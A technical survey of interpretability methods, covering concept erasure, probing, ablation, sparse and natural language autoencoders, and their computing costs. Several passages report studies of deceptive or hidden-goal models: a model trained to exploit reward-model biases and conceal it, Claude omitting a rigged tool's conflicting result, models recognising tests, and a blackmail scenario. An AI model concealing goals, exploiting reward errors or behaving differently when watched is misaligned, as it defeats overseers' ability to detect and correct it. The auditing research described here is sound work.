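Later methods of concept erasure delete less of the vector. They aim to remove one property and leave everything else as it was. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) uses usable information to define success. If h is the erasing function, X the vector and Z the property, erasure succeeds when

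I_V(h(X) → Z) < ε

where V is the family of linear classifiers and ε is a small threshold. At zero, the vector no longer helps any linear classifier predict the property.

*LEACE* (2023) reaches zero by removing all covariance between the vector and the property. When the label of each example is known, the formula is

X′ = X − Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺ (Z − E[Z])

Here Σ_XZ is the covariance between the vector and the label, and Σ_ZZ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the label's covariance. The formula subtracts from each coordinate the variation that a linear regression on the label would predict, leaving the coordinate's average unchanged. In layer B, the second unit is y itself, so it becomes y − (y − ½) = ½ for every input. The first unit doesn't change, because a is independent of y.

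The main version of LEACE doesn't need the label of a new example. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), it makes the smallest average change to the vectors, measured by squared distance, of any method that applies a linear map plus a constant. It removes at most one direction for a yes-or-no property, while Elazar and colleagues had to delete 22 and 36 directions for phrase boundaries.

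But in layer A, y has no covariance with either unit, so LEACE leaves the layer unchanged. If the next layer can compute XOR, the output also stays the same, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use y.

Even some linear scores can still differ between groups after erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that two groups can have the same average score but rank differently. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0, while in the other 90% score 1 and the rest score −9. Both averages are 0, but a random member of the second group scores higher than a member of the first 90% of the time.

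An intervention therefore has to meet two demands. It should be complete, meaning that it fully removes or changes the target property, and selective, meaning that it leaves other properties alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores both from 0 to 1 and combines them in a harmonic mean:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Doing nothing is perfectly selective but not at all complete, so its reliability is 0. An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 scores 0.64.

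*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful interventions can remove more of a property but may also do more collateral damage. If the model's behaviour then changes, it is hard to tell whether the removal or the damage caused the change.

The scores come from probes. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), for example, measures selectivity by how far a probe's predictions about another property shift after the intervention. Its method achieved perfect completeness on Llama 3 8B. But a probe can use a different part of the layer from the one the network uses. In layer C, an intervention that changed only the third unit would score as complete if the probe read that unit, even though the network would still be using the second.

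### Does information predict damage?

If the network used whatever information its units held, ablating the most informative units should do the most damage. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this on three image classifiers. They first measured each unit's class selectivity:

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class it responds to most and μ_rest is its average for the other classes. The measure is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for one that responds to a single class.

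Class selectivity poorly predicted how much damage ablating a unit did. In a network for recognising handwritten digits, the rank correlation between class selectivity and the effect of ablation was 0.095. In a network for small photographs, it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage. Morcos and colleagues repeated the tests with mutual information between the unit and the class. The results were a little less consistent, but it was generally a poor predictor too.

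In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ranked the units of small classifiers by mutual information with the class, treating each unit as either on or off, and removed more and more of them. When they ranked all the units of a digit classifier together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing units at random. When they ranked each layer separately in networks with ReLU units, removing the more informative units generally did more damage, as expected.

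The two results are compatible because the layers differ. Units in the first hidden layer detect general features that individually carry little information about the class, but the second layer depends on them. Units in the second layer carry more information about the class, but many are duplicates, so the network can work without some of them. Pooling the layers makes information look harmful. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses in the combined data.

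This partly supports mutual information as a guide to what the network uses, but only within a layer. Even then, the relationship was less clear for sigmoid units and for networks that used batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling activations during training. Amjad and colleagues also give two examples in which the measure must fail. Two identical units would both score highly, although the network needs only one of them. If the class is the XOR of two units, each unit would score zero, even though the network needs both.

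An average over all classes can also hide damage. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that single units mattered little for overall accuracy but could matter a lot for particular classes. Amjad and colleagues cite its finding that removing the ten most informative units for a class from one layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, lowered detection of that class by more than 40% on average.

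### The synergistic core

Identical units are the standard example of redundancy, and XOR pairs are the standard example of synergy, so separating information into redundant and synergistic parts might predict the damage from removing units better than total information does. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested this on the attention heads they had ranked from most redundant to most synergistic. They removed heads one after another and compared the model's next-token probabilities with the intact model's at every step of the same text. In all four models tested, removing the most synergistic heads first changed the probabilities more than removing heads in random order.

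A model's probabilities can change without its ability declining, so they also added random noise to a quarter of the heads and tested the models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise was in the most synergistic heads and least when it was in the most redundant ones. In another experiment, they trained only half the heads of a small mathematics model. With reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half improved the model more than training the redundant half or a random half, but with supervised training there was no significant difference.

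The results fit Riedl and Rosas's explanation that losing one source can destroy synergistic information, whereas redundant information survives as long as one copy does. The model may therefore still use the information in redundant heads, even though damaging them has little effect.

The comparison also pools heads from different layers, a weakness that Amjad and colleagues identified. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads come from all layers. The middle layers might be important to mathematics for reasons unrelated to synergy. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads within the same layer would be a fairer test.

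### A truth probe in Gemma 2

The studies above ablated units, heads or whole properties. *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026) examines a single probe, a direction in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98). The researchers gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False".

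They then ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder in two ways. One ranking was by |w·dᵢ|, which measures how closely feature i's direction dᵢ matches the probe's direction w. The other was by how much a small change in the feature's activation would change the model's preference for "True" over "False", on average over the statements. The two rankings had little in common:

| Features taken from the top of each ranking | Features in both | Expected by chance |
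|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 7 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 22 | 2.44 |

An overlap of about 12% is far more than chance would produce, but most of the features closest to the probe are not among those the output is most sensitive to.

The researchers next subtracted groups of features from the residual stream. Removing features that ranked high in both rankings flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing equally large groups flipped 6% of the answers if the features ranked high only for the probe, and 1% if they were random. However, removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so garbled output did not cause the flips.

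The order of the three groups stayed the same in repeated tests, but the gap between the first two was sometimes smaller. When the researchers chose the features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, removing shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%. Removing more features didn't always flip more answers. The rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features removed and fell to 10% with all 126 removed, because the last ones pushed the answer the other way.

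Removing shared features didn't make the model more honest. In a test on 800 statements, its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". It had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, which explains part of this gap, but it still changed 12% of its "True" answers and only 4% of its "False" answers. So these features seem to push the model towards saying "True", which is not the same as representing whether a statement is true.

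Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of the answers, so the model does use what the probe found. The researchers also chose 16 features by how much they contributed to the probe's reading, which depends on how active they are as well as where they point. Removing these flipped 17.6% of the answers, more than removing 16 shared features. Removing the 16 features to which the output was most sensitive flipped only 5.4%, partly because such a feature may be inactive on most statements. The main error was therefore to judge features by direction alone.

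Over 80% of the answers stayed the same even after the whole direction was deleted. The model may have had other evidence about the answer, or its preference may have been too strong for this change to reverse. The study can't distinguish these explanations, and its main results come from one probe, one layer and one model. The autoencoder also left about a fifth of the variation in the activations unexplained, and removing features can't test whatever is in that part.

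### Changing the content

Removing a feature shows whether the output depends on it. Replacing it with another feature is a stricter test, because the output then has to change in a particular way. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

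General damage would hardly ever produce the capital of the substituted state, so this is strong evidence that the model can look up a capital from those features. It doesn't show that this is the only way the model gets the answer, because the model might also have a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin that the new features outweighed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar by editing text. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". The natural language autoencoder's description of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, and the model duly ended the second line with "rabbit". To change the plan, they rewrote the description with "mouse" for "rabbit", "house" for "habit" and "cheese" for "carrot". They then turned both versions back into activations and added the difference Δ to the original vector h:

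h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When α, which sets the strength of the change, was high enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the change worked only about half the time, and some of the successes were odd, such as a line ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the autoencoder may have rebuilt it imperfectly.

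This shows that the edited direction can influence the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the original description captured the plan accurately, since a strong push towards mice might change the ending even if the model had not chosen "rabbit" in advance. It would be useful to compare the effect of the same push on prompts where the description mentions no planned rhyme.

### Backup pathways and unnatural activations

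An ablation that changes nothing can also mislead. Suppose the toy network's output is the larger of layer C's second and third units, instead of just the second. Setting either unit to zero changes nothing, because the other still holds y, but setting both to zero makes the output 0 for every input. A researcher who tested one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that the network used neither.

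Real networks have this kind of redundancy, and *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites it as a reason to distrust conclusions from single-unit ablation. In one layer of a network that classifies small photographs, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the most informative units before the network could no longer classify, even though 100 of those units were enough for full performance.

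Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found something similar in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Munigety used a sparse autoencoder to find features that responded strongly to a particular name when it was the right answer and only weakly when it was the wrong one. Removing one of these features reduced the right name's lead by about 0.7 logits on the prompts it applied to, but the model still got 98% of the answers right when 15 of them were removed together.

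Munigety attributes this to redundant pathways. That is plausible, but most of the 15 features concern names that don't appear in a given prompt, so the test removes only a few relevant features at a time. The lead initially averaged 3.7 logits, so a loss of 0.7 would rarely reverse it.

Among the ten features Munigety examined most closely, removing a feature tended to matter less the more exclusively it responded to its name as the answer (r = −0.56). When Munigety rephrased the sentences, the features still responded reliably but became a much poorer way to control the model, as the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. By contrast, an attention head that carries the name to the end of the sentence kept nearly all of its effect.

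Ablation can also make unused information look important, by creating activations that the network never produces itself. In layer C, the second and third units always match. Suppose the output is the second unit plus the difference between the second and the third. On real inputs the difference is always zero, so the third unit contributes nothing beyond what the second provides. But setting the third unit to zero when y = 1 makes the difference 1, which raises the output from 1 to 2.

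Using a more typical value may not help. The third unit's average is 0.5, which no input produces. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units in an image classifier to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero, while Amjad and colleagues found the opposite in a few of their networks. Copying a value from another input is better, but copying only one of the two units can still create a mismatch between them.

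Changing the input avoids this problem, since the network then computes all its activations in the usual way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this to investigate why Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, which might have explained the choice of language, but the model still answered in Russian when they replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Such a test can rule out one clue in the text, but it can't isolate a single feature, because changing even one word can alter many activations.

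## What a person learns from the result

Every intervention tests an existing idea about what a layer represents. An information measure gives a number for a property that someone chose in advance. Reading activations produces labels or sentences, which can name a property nobody was looking for but can also be wrong.

In an example from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026), a model received two similar logic puzzles, one of which contradicted itself, and answered "Noor is the youngest" to both. The paper's method, which extends the Jacobian lens from single tokens to phrases, produced "youngest person" for the consistent puzzle and "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory one.

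A probe trained on labelled puzzles of both kinds could probably have found this difference too. Its result would be a figure such as 0.9 bits out of 1, which shows how well a reader can tell the two kinds apart across many puzzles. The phrase required no labels, but it describes only one puzzle, and such phrases are not very reliable. In tests on five models, the Jacobian lens ranked the right phrase in its top ten for 37% of prompts, and a newer lens did so for 55%.

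The outputs therefore suit different decisions:

| Output | Decisions it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bits about a chosen property | Which layer to monitor for a known property; whether a given reader can still extract a private attribute | Nothing about properties that nobody chose |
| A feature with a label | Which inputs to inspect; which direction to remove in an experiment | The label may fit only something that usually accompanies the property |
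| A description in words | Which explanation to test; which training data to search | Some of the statements are false |

Labels are weak because researchers usually score them by how well they predict a feature's activity on other text. The OpenAI researchers who introduced this procedure in 2023 warned, as Šekrst and Geld recall, that the score can't separate what a feature responds to from something correlated with it. Suppose every apology in the test text comes from a customer-service email. The labels "apologies" and "customer-service emails" would then score equally well, and only an apology in, say, a novel would show which was right. Heap and colleagues also found that features of untrained networks can score about as well as those of trained ones, which is another reason not to rely on the score alone.

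### Descriptions in audits

The best evidence that descriptions are useful comes from audits of Anthropic's own models with natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words and then reconstruct the activation from that description. These descriptions led researchers to suspect the mismatched training examples that caused Claude Opus 4.6 to reply unexpectedly in Russian and other languages.

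To check that they had not picked out a phrase that appeared by chance, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took five conversations in which the model had switched to five different languages, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. They also suggested that the model treated the user as a non-native speaker of English. Once the researchers had found the faulty examples, their case no longer depended on the descriptions being accurate.

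In another case, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. Their reading is reasonable, but the graph supports only the claim about the earlier calculation.

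A harder problem is evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in ordinary use, and it may not mention its suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens of each transcript and had a language model judge whether each description referred to a test. They counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 did. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so they checked whether the measure moved as expected when they changed the conditions:

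- **Tests against ordinary use.** The measure exceeded 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Among 50 internal coding transcripts, it picked out two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.
- **Steering.** Pushing activations towards a direction associated with being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and pushing the other way lowered it.
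- **More realistic prompts.** Rewriting the prompts to look like ordinary requests lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were within noise.

The percentages are useful for comparing conditions, but they don't measure how strongly a model believes anything. They also depend on the number of tokens sampled. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, sampling 50 tokens from each transcript would wrongly count about 5% of transcripts as aware. The method can also miss awareness. In a scenario that gave Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer, Claude said it suspected a test more often than the descriptions mentioned one. Even the descriptions of tokens next to such a remark didn't mention a test.

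The auditing benchmark has a known answer. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training). They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The biases included adding chocolate to recipes and not suggesting that people see a doctor. An auditing agent, itself a language model, had to discover the root cause of the trained model's odd habits, which was that it knew they exploited errors in reward models.

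An investigator can learn more from a sentence than from a list of labels. Agents with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences, could find the root cause without access to any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

However, the descriptions did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. They also gave no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining documents, because a simple search quickly found the fictional study. An autoencoder trained on a later layer revealed particular biases but not the root cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which seems fair but favours tools of this kind.

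### False statements

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how far the descriptions can be trusted by having a language model extract each description's claims about the input text and check them. The descriptions made false claims at what they call a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training.

Claims in the descriptions about the general theme were more often true than claims about names, quotations or other details. False claims were usually still related to the text. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, a description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. A claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens. Removing true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but this difference was too noisy to be a good test of any single claim.

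They advise reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur, and confirming anything important by another method. This works for the language-switching case, where the theme was "Russian" and the details hardly mattered. It is less helpful when a decision depends on a detail, such as which rule a model is about to break.

Training can reduce the errors. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a short final phase of training that rewarded claims a language model could verify and penalised claims it could show to be false. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only clear drawback was that descriptions became less sensitive to concepts that researchers had injected into the activations. When the researchers applied the same reward throughout a longer run, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The reward covers only claims that can be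 checked against the text, so it doesn't show whether claims about the model's own reasoning became more accurate.

Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, are prone to similar errors. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles often gave answers too vague to disprove, and that they confidently made things up when pushed to be specific. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by 10%.

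### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld argued that the problem is more fundamental than an error rate. They divide a description into a part that identifies the activation and a part that explains what it does. Their example describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a false account that affects the reconstruction just as little, would leave the score unchanged.

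A related system shows how different identifying an activation can be from describing it. In *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev trained a similar pair of models on activations from Qwen3-8B. When the second model turned a description back into an activation, the nearest match among 1,000 candidates was the original 95.7% of the time. By Fano's inequality, a standard bound that relates errors to information, the descriptions must carry at least 9.3 of the roughly 10 bits needed to pick one of 1,000 candidates.

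Chalnev then asked yes-or-no questions about the text. A language model answered them from the descriptions, and a linear probe answered them from the activations:

| Question (activation at the last token) | Linear probe | Reader of the description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of the person described | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Sports or another topic | 94.2% | 91.5% |
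| Past tense or not | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Training on text in several languages raised the last figure to 78.5%, still well below the probe's. In simple arithmetic with two-digit answers, a probe always found the first digit, while the descriptions included it 52% of the time and never included the full answer.

The comparison is a little unfair, because each probe was trained on labels for its question, while the system wrote its descriptions without being given the question. Chalnev concludes that someone who already knows what to ask should train a probe.

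*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested the objection more directly on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. It compared descriptions by how closely the reconstructor could match the true activation from each one. The original description gave a closer match than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. Against copies with one claim made false, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", it gave the closer match only 60% of the time, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73% that includes chance. Rewording a description without changing its meaning disturbed the reconstruction far more than falsifying one claim did.

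The same paper cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started an autoencoder from deliberately implausible descriptions. After training, it explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as the standard version's 70%, but a language model judged only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version's. So the training objective did little to remove implausible claims.

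One could reply that nobody has to rely on reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues backed up each case study with another method, such as steering, attribution graphs or inspecting training data. One steering test used a prompt that rewarded even numbers. They changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in descriptions of the prompt, and the resulting change to the activations made Claude choose odd numbers more often.

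Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests show that a state affects the model's choice, but point out that the state could represent the instructions rather than a belief. The evaluation-awareness results show that some state differs between evaluations and ordinary use, but that state might represent the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested. Šekrst and Geld add that independent checks are hardest to find when auditors most need them, such as when a model has a hidden goal that nobody planted.

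The objection is sound against using the reconstruction score as evidence for an explanation, but much weaker against using descriptions as leads. Some decisions also don't need the explanation to be exactly right. If the awareness measure falls when a developer makes a test more realistic, the developer has a reason to use the new version, whatever the underlying state represents. Concluding that a model behaved well only because it believed someone was watching would require more evidence. For claims like that, Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the explanatory part separately and marking it as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. They would also treat the error rate on checkable claims as the minimum error rate for claims that nobody can check.

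### Does a description add anything to the text?

Even a true description may be of little use if a person could have learned the same thing by reading the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on verbalisers that predate natural language autoencoders. The verbalisers received activations from text about, say, a country and had to name its currency. Across six kinds of fact, a trained Llama 3.1 8B verbaliser was right 64% of the time, as was the ordinary model when it received only the text and the question.

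Li and colleagues then taught a model facts about invented people that the verbaliser had not been trained on. When the facts followed stereotypes associated with the names, the trained verbaliser got the country of origin right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%. With made-up names and attributes, the verbaliser scored zero on every question, although the model under study had learned the answers. In the reverse test, the verbaliser had learned the facts and the model under study had not, yet the verbaliser still gave the learned answer 12–45% of the time. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the pattern suggests that the verbaliser often answered from what it had learned itself.

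Here the two approaches meet, because the worry is about conditional information. If X is the input text, D the description and Y what the reader wants to know, the description adds

I(Y;D|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,D)

A description of an activation can add information beyond the text only if the reader doesn't fully know the model or has limited computing power. Otherwise, the added information is zero, because the text determines the activation, and the description depends only on the activation and some random choices of wording.

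The first condition holds when an auditor suspects that fine-tuning has hidden something in a model. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that, before a model had generated any tokens, descriptions of its activations could reveal what it had been fine-tuned to do. The most informative activations came from tokens before the user's prompt. The text there was the same for every secret, so it could not have revealed which one the model held. Bersia and Gaintseva found that linear probes could tell their secret-word models apart even when the models processed the same text. However, such a probe might be recognising some other trace of the fine-tuning rather than the word itself.

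The second condition turns the question into one about usable information, as in conditional probing. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. The model was given either the text or descriptions of four to eight of its own activations on that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the request. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was more accurate than this from the text alone. So the descriptions helped a weaker model use information that a stronger model could extract directly from the text.

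This is encouraging, but Qwen3-8B never saw the text and the descriptions together, so the test doesn't measure exactly what the descriptions add to the text. The verbaliser may also have worked out some of the answers itself. The same paper cites a finding that several ways of reading activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

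### Scoring a dictionary in bits

The approaches also meet in the choice of a feature dictionary. In *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey apply minimum description length to sparse autoencoders. In general, a score of this kind adds up three costs:

total bits = bits for the dictionary + bits for the active features + bits for the remaining error

Sparsity alone is a poor guide because a dictionary with a separate feature for every input would be exact and use only one feature at a time, yet be no simpler than the data. The first cost reflects this lack of simplicity.

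The XOR example shows how the choice can change. An autoencoder on layer B can rebuild every vector exactly with either of two dictionaries. If one describes each feature's activity separately, the costs are:

| Dictionary | Average sparsity penalty | Bits for the active features |
|---|---|---|
| One feature for each unit | λ | 2 |
| "Only the first", "only the second" and "both" | 0.85λ | 2.43 |

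Each feature in the first dictionary is active half the time and takes 1 bit to encode. The second dictionary has three features, each active a quarter of the time and taking 0.81 bits. The sparsity penalty is lower for the second dictionary, which splits y between two features, but the description length is shorter for the first, which has a single feature for y and fewer directions to send.

Describing the features separately suits the purpose because a person also has to understand them one at a time. A joint code could describe them instead, and it would take 2 bits for either dictionary.

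The score still doesn't show what a feature means. Layer A has the same four vectors as layer B, so each dictionary gets the same score on both layers, although neither dictionary has a feature for y. A compact dictionary can also lose a property that varies little. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines which readouts survive sparse compression. To test this for a chosen property, one can train the same kind of probe on the original activations and on the dictionary's reconstruction, then compare the usable information in bits.

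## What each method costs and what the cost buys

The methods differ greatly in how much computing they need. For example, a probe that checks a dictionary needs far less than the dictionary itself. The methods also differ in when people have to do the work, since some need labelled examples at the start and others produce output that someone has to interpret afterwards.

| Method | Computing to set up | Computing per input | Labelled data | Human time |
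|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One small classifier | About 8,000 operations per token | A new set for each property | Mostly labelling |
| Description length (online code) | About one more probe | None (it scores a whole dataset) | The same set | Little extra |
| Neural estimator of mutual information | A new network for each layer | None (it scores a whole dataset) | None for information about the input | Checking for ceilings |
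| Pairwise information decomposition | Every pair of units | None (it needs many recorded steps) | None | Choosing a definition |
| Sparse autoencoder | About a billion weights for one layer | About 1/15 of the model's own computing | None | Labelling features |
| Attribution graph | Transcoders for every layer | A new graph for each prompt | None | Grouping features in each graph |
| Natural language autoencoder | 576 chip-hours for one layer, plus a warm start | About 500 generated words or word pieces per activation | Summaries by another model | Reading and checking |

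The last row uses measurements from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues on a model with 27 billion weights. Most of the other figures are rough calculations for a model with 8 billion weights and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

### Probes and information estimates

The network computes its activations anyway, so a linear probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number in the activation vector, or about 8,000 operations per token. The network performs about 16 billion operations per token, two million times as many.

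Labelling the data for a probe costs more than the computing. Voita and Titov's part-of-speech training data had 950,028 labelled words, and a probe for another property would need new labels.

The online code trains probes on growing shares of the data. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the share for each new probe, up to 50%. The ten shares add up to 100.05%, so if training time is proportional to the number of examples, training all ten probes takes about as long as training one on the full dataset. A researcher who also wants that ordinary probe, for its accuracy, needs roughly twice the training time. The extra training produces a measure that can separate real labels from random ones when accuracy can't.

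The variational code takes more work because it needs a special probe, which Voita and Titov trained for 200 passes through the data.

Estimating a layer's information about the input requires no labels, but each layer needs its own scoring network. A contrastive estimator that compares every input in a batch with every vector makes 16,384 comparisons for a batch of 128, and its estimate cannot exceed 7 bits. Raising that ceiling by one bit requires doubling the batch size, which quadruples the number of comparisons. A ceiling of 20 bits would require about a trillion comparisons per batch, and the result would still be one number for the layer.

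Pairwise decomposition has a similar problem, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of units. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs. Its roughly 459,000 MLP units would form about 105 billion pairs.

### Dictionaries, graphs and lenses

A sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features for a vector of 4,096 numbers has about 537 million weights in its encoder and as many in its decoder. Running the encoder takes about a billion operations per token, which is far more than a probe needs but still little compared with running the model. Training takes more computation. "Towards Monosemanticity" used 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model, and getting that many from a large model means running it on 8 billion tokens of text. A person or, more often, another language model then has to describe the features.

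Many researchers avoid most of the computation needed to train sparse autoencoders by using published collections such as Gemma Scope. They can also use the same autoencoder for any number of questions, whereas they would have to train a new probe for each one.

Attribution graphs need transcoders for the whole model. In a cross-layer transcoder for 32 layers, the features at the first layer write to 32 layers, those at the second write to 31, and so on, which makes 528 decoders. With the 32 encoders, that is 560 matrices, whereas separate transcoders for each layer would have 64 in total. Even with a trained transcoder, each prompt needs its own graph, which a person has to interpret.

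Looking for something unexpected takes less work with trained lenses, because the model's own output supplies the training target. A full tuned lens for vectors of 4,096 numbers has about 16.8 million weights. Pettyjohn and colleagues reduce this to about 0.5 million by restricting the learned part to the product of two narrow matrices. They trained 482 of these smaller lenses for a model with 70 billion weights, covering attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream. The same number of full-sized lenses would together have nearly half as many weights as the model.

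### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder needs a full copy of the model and a truncated one. For a layer two-thirds of the way through a 27-billion-weight model, that means training roughly 27 + 18 = 45 billion weights, first on summaries as a warm start and then with reinforcement learning.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 chips each, or 16 × 36 = 576 chip-hours. The training covered only one layer and raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. At the same rate, covering every layer of a 60-layer model would take up to 35,000 chip-hours.

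Using the trained autoencoder also takes a lot of compute. At about 500 tokens per description, reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would generate 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of anything much longer. Their tests for evaluation awareness sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, which still meant generating about 25,000 tokens per transcript. An autoencoder seems to work on other fine-tuned versions of the same model, so it may not need retraining for each one, although they did not study this carefully.

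Verbalisers can describe things nobody had thought to look for, as in the audit where agents identified the root cause of a model's odd habits. The compute they require is harder to justify when someone can already name the property of interest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes might also detect a model's unspoken awareness that it is being evaluated. When they turned their verbalisers into activation oracles, which answer specific questions, a simpler form of pretraining that used less compute often worked about as well.

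### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

In principle, a dictionary should help with known properties too. If its features match the model's concepts, a probe could use a few relevant features instead of thousands of coordinates that mix those concepts together. It might then need fewer examples and be less likely to fit accidental patterns.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, with questions such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence implies another. They used Gemma-2-9B with Gemma Scope dictionaries and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For each dataset, they picked the features (usually 16 or 128) whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them.

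Kantamneni and colleagues compared sparse probes with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Comparing the best of many sparse probes with a single baseline would have been unfair, so in most tests they simulated a researcher who chose whichever method did best on validation data. They then checked whether adding sparse probes to the choices improved the test score.

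| Condition | What they varied | Effect of using sparse-autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 1,024 balanced examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 datasets; average score slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels at risk of being flipped | No improvement over logistic regression |
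| Changed inputs | Eight datasets with, for example, translated text | Often worse than logistic regression |

One feature shows why changed inputs caused problems. It detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (AUC 0.99, where guessing scores 0.5), but it was inactive on the French translation, and its AUC fell to 0.64.

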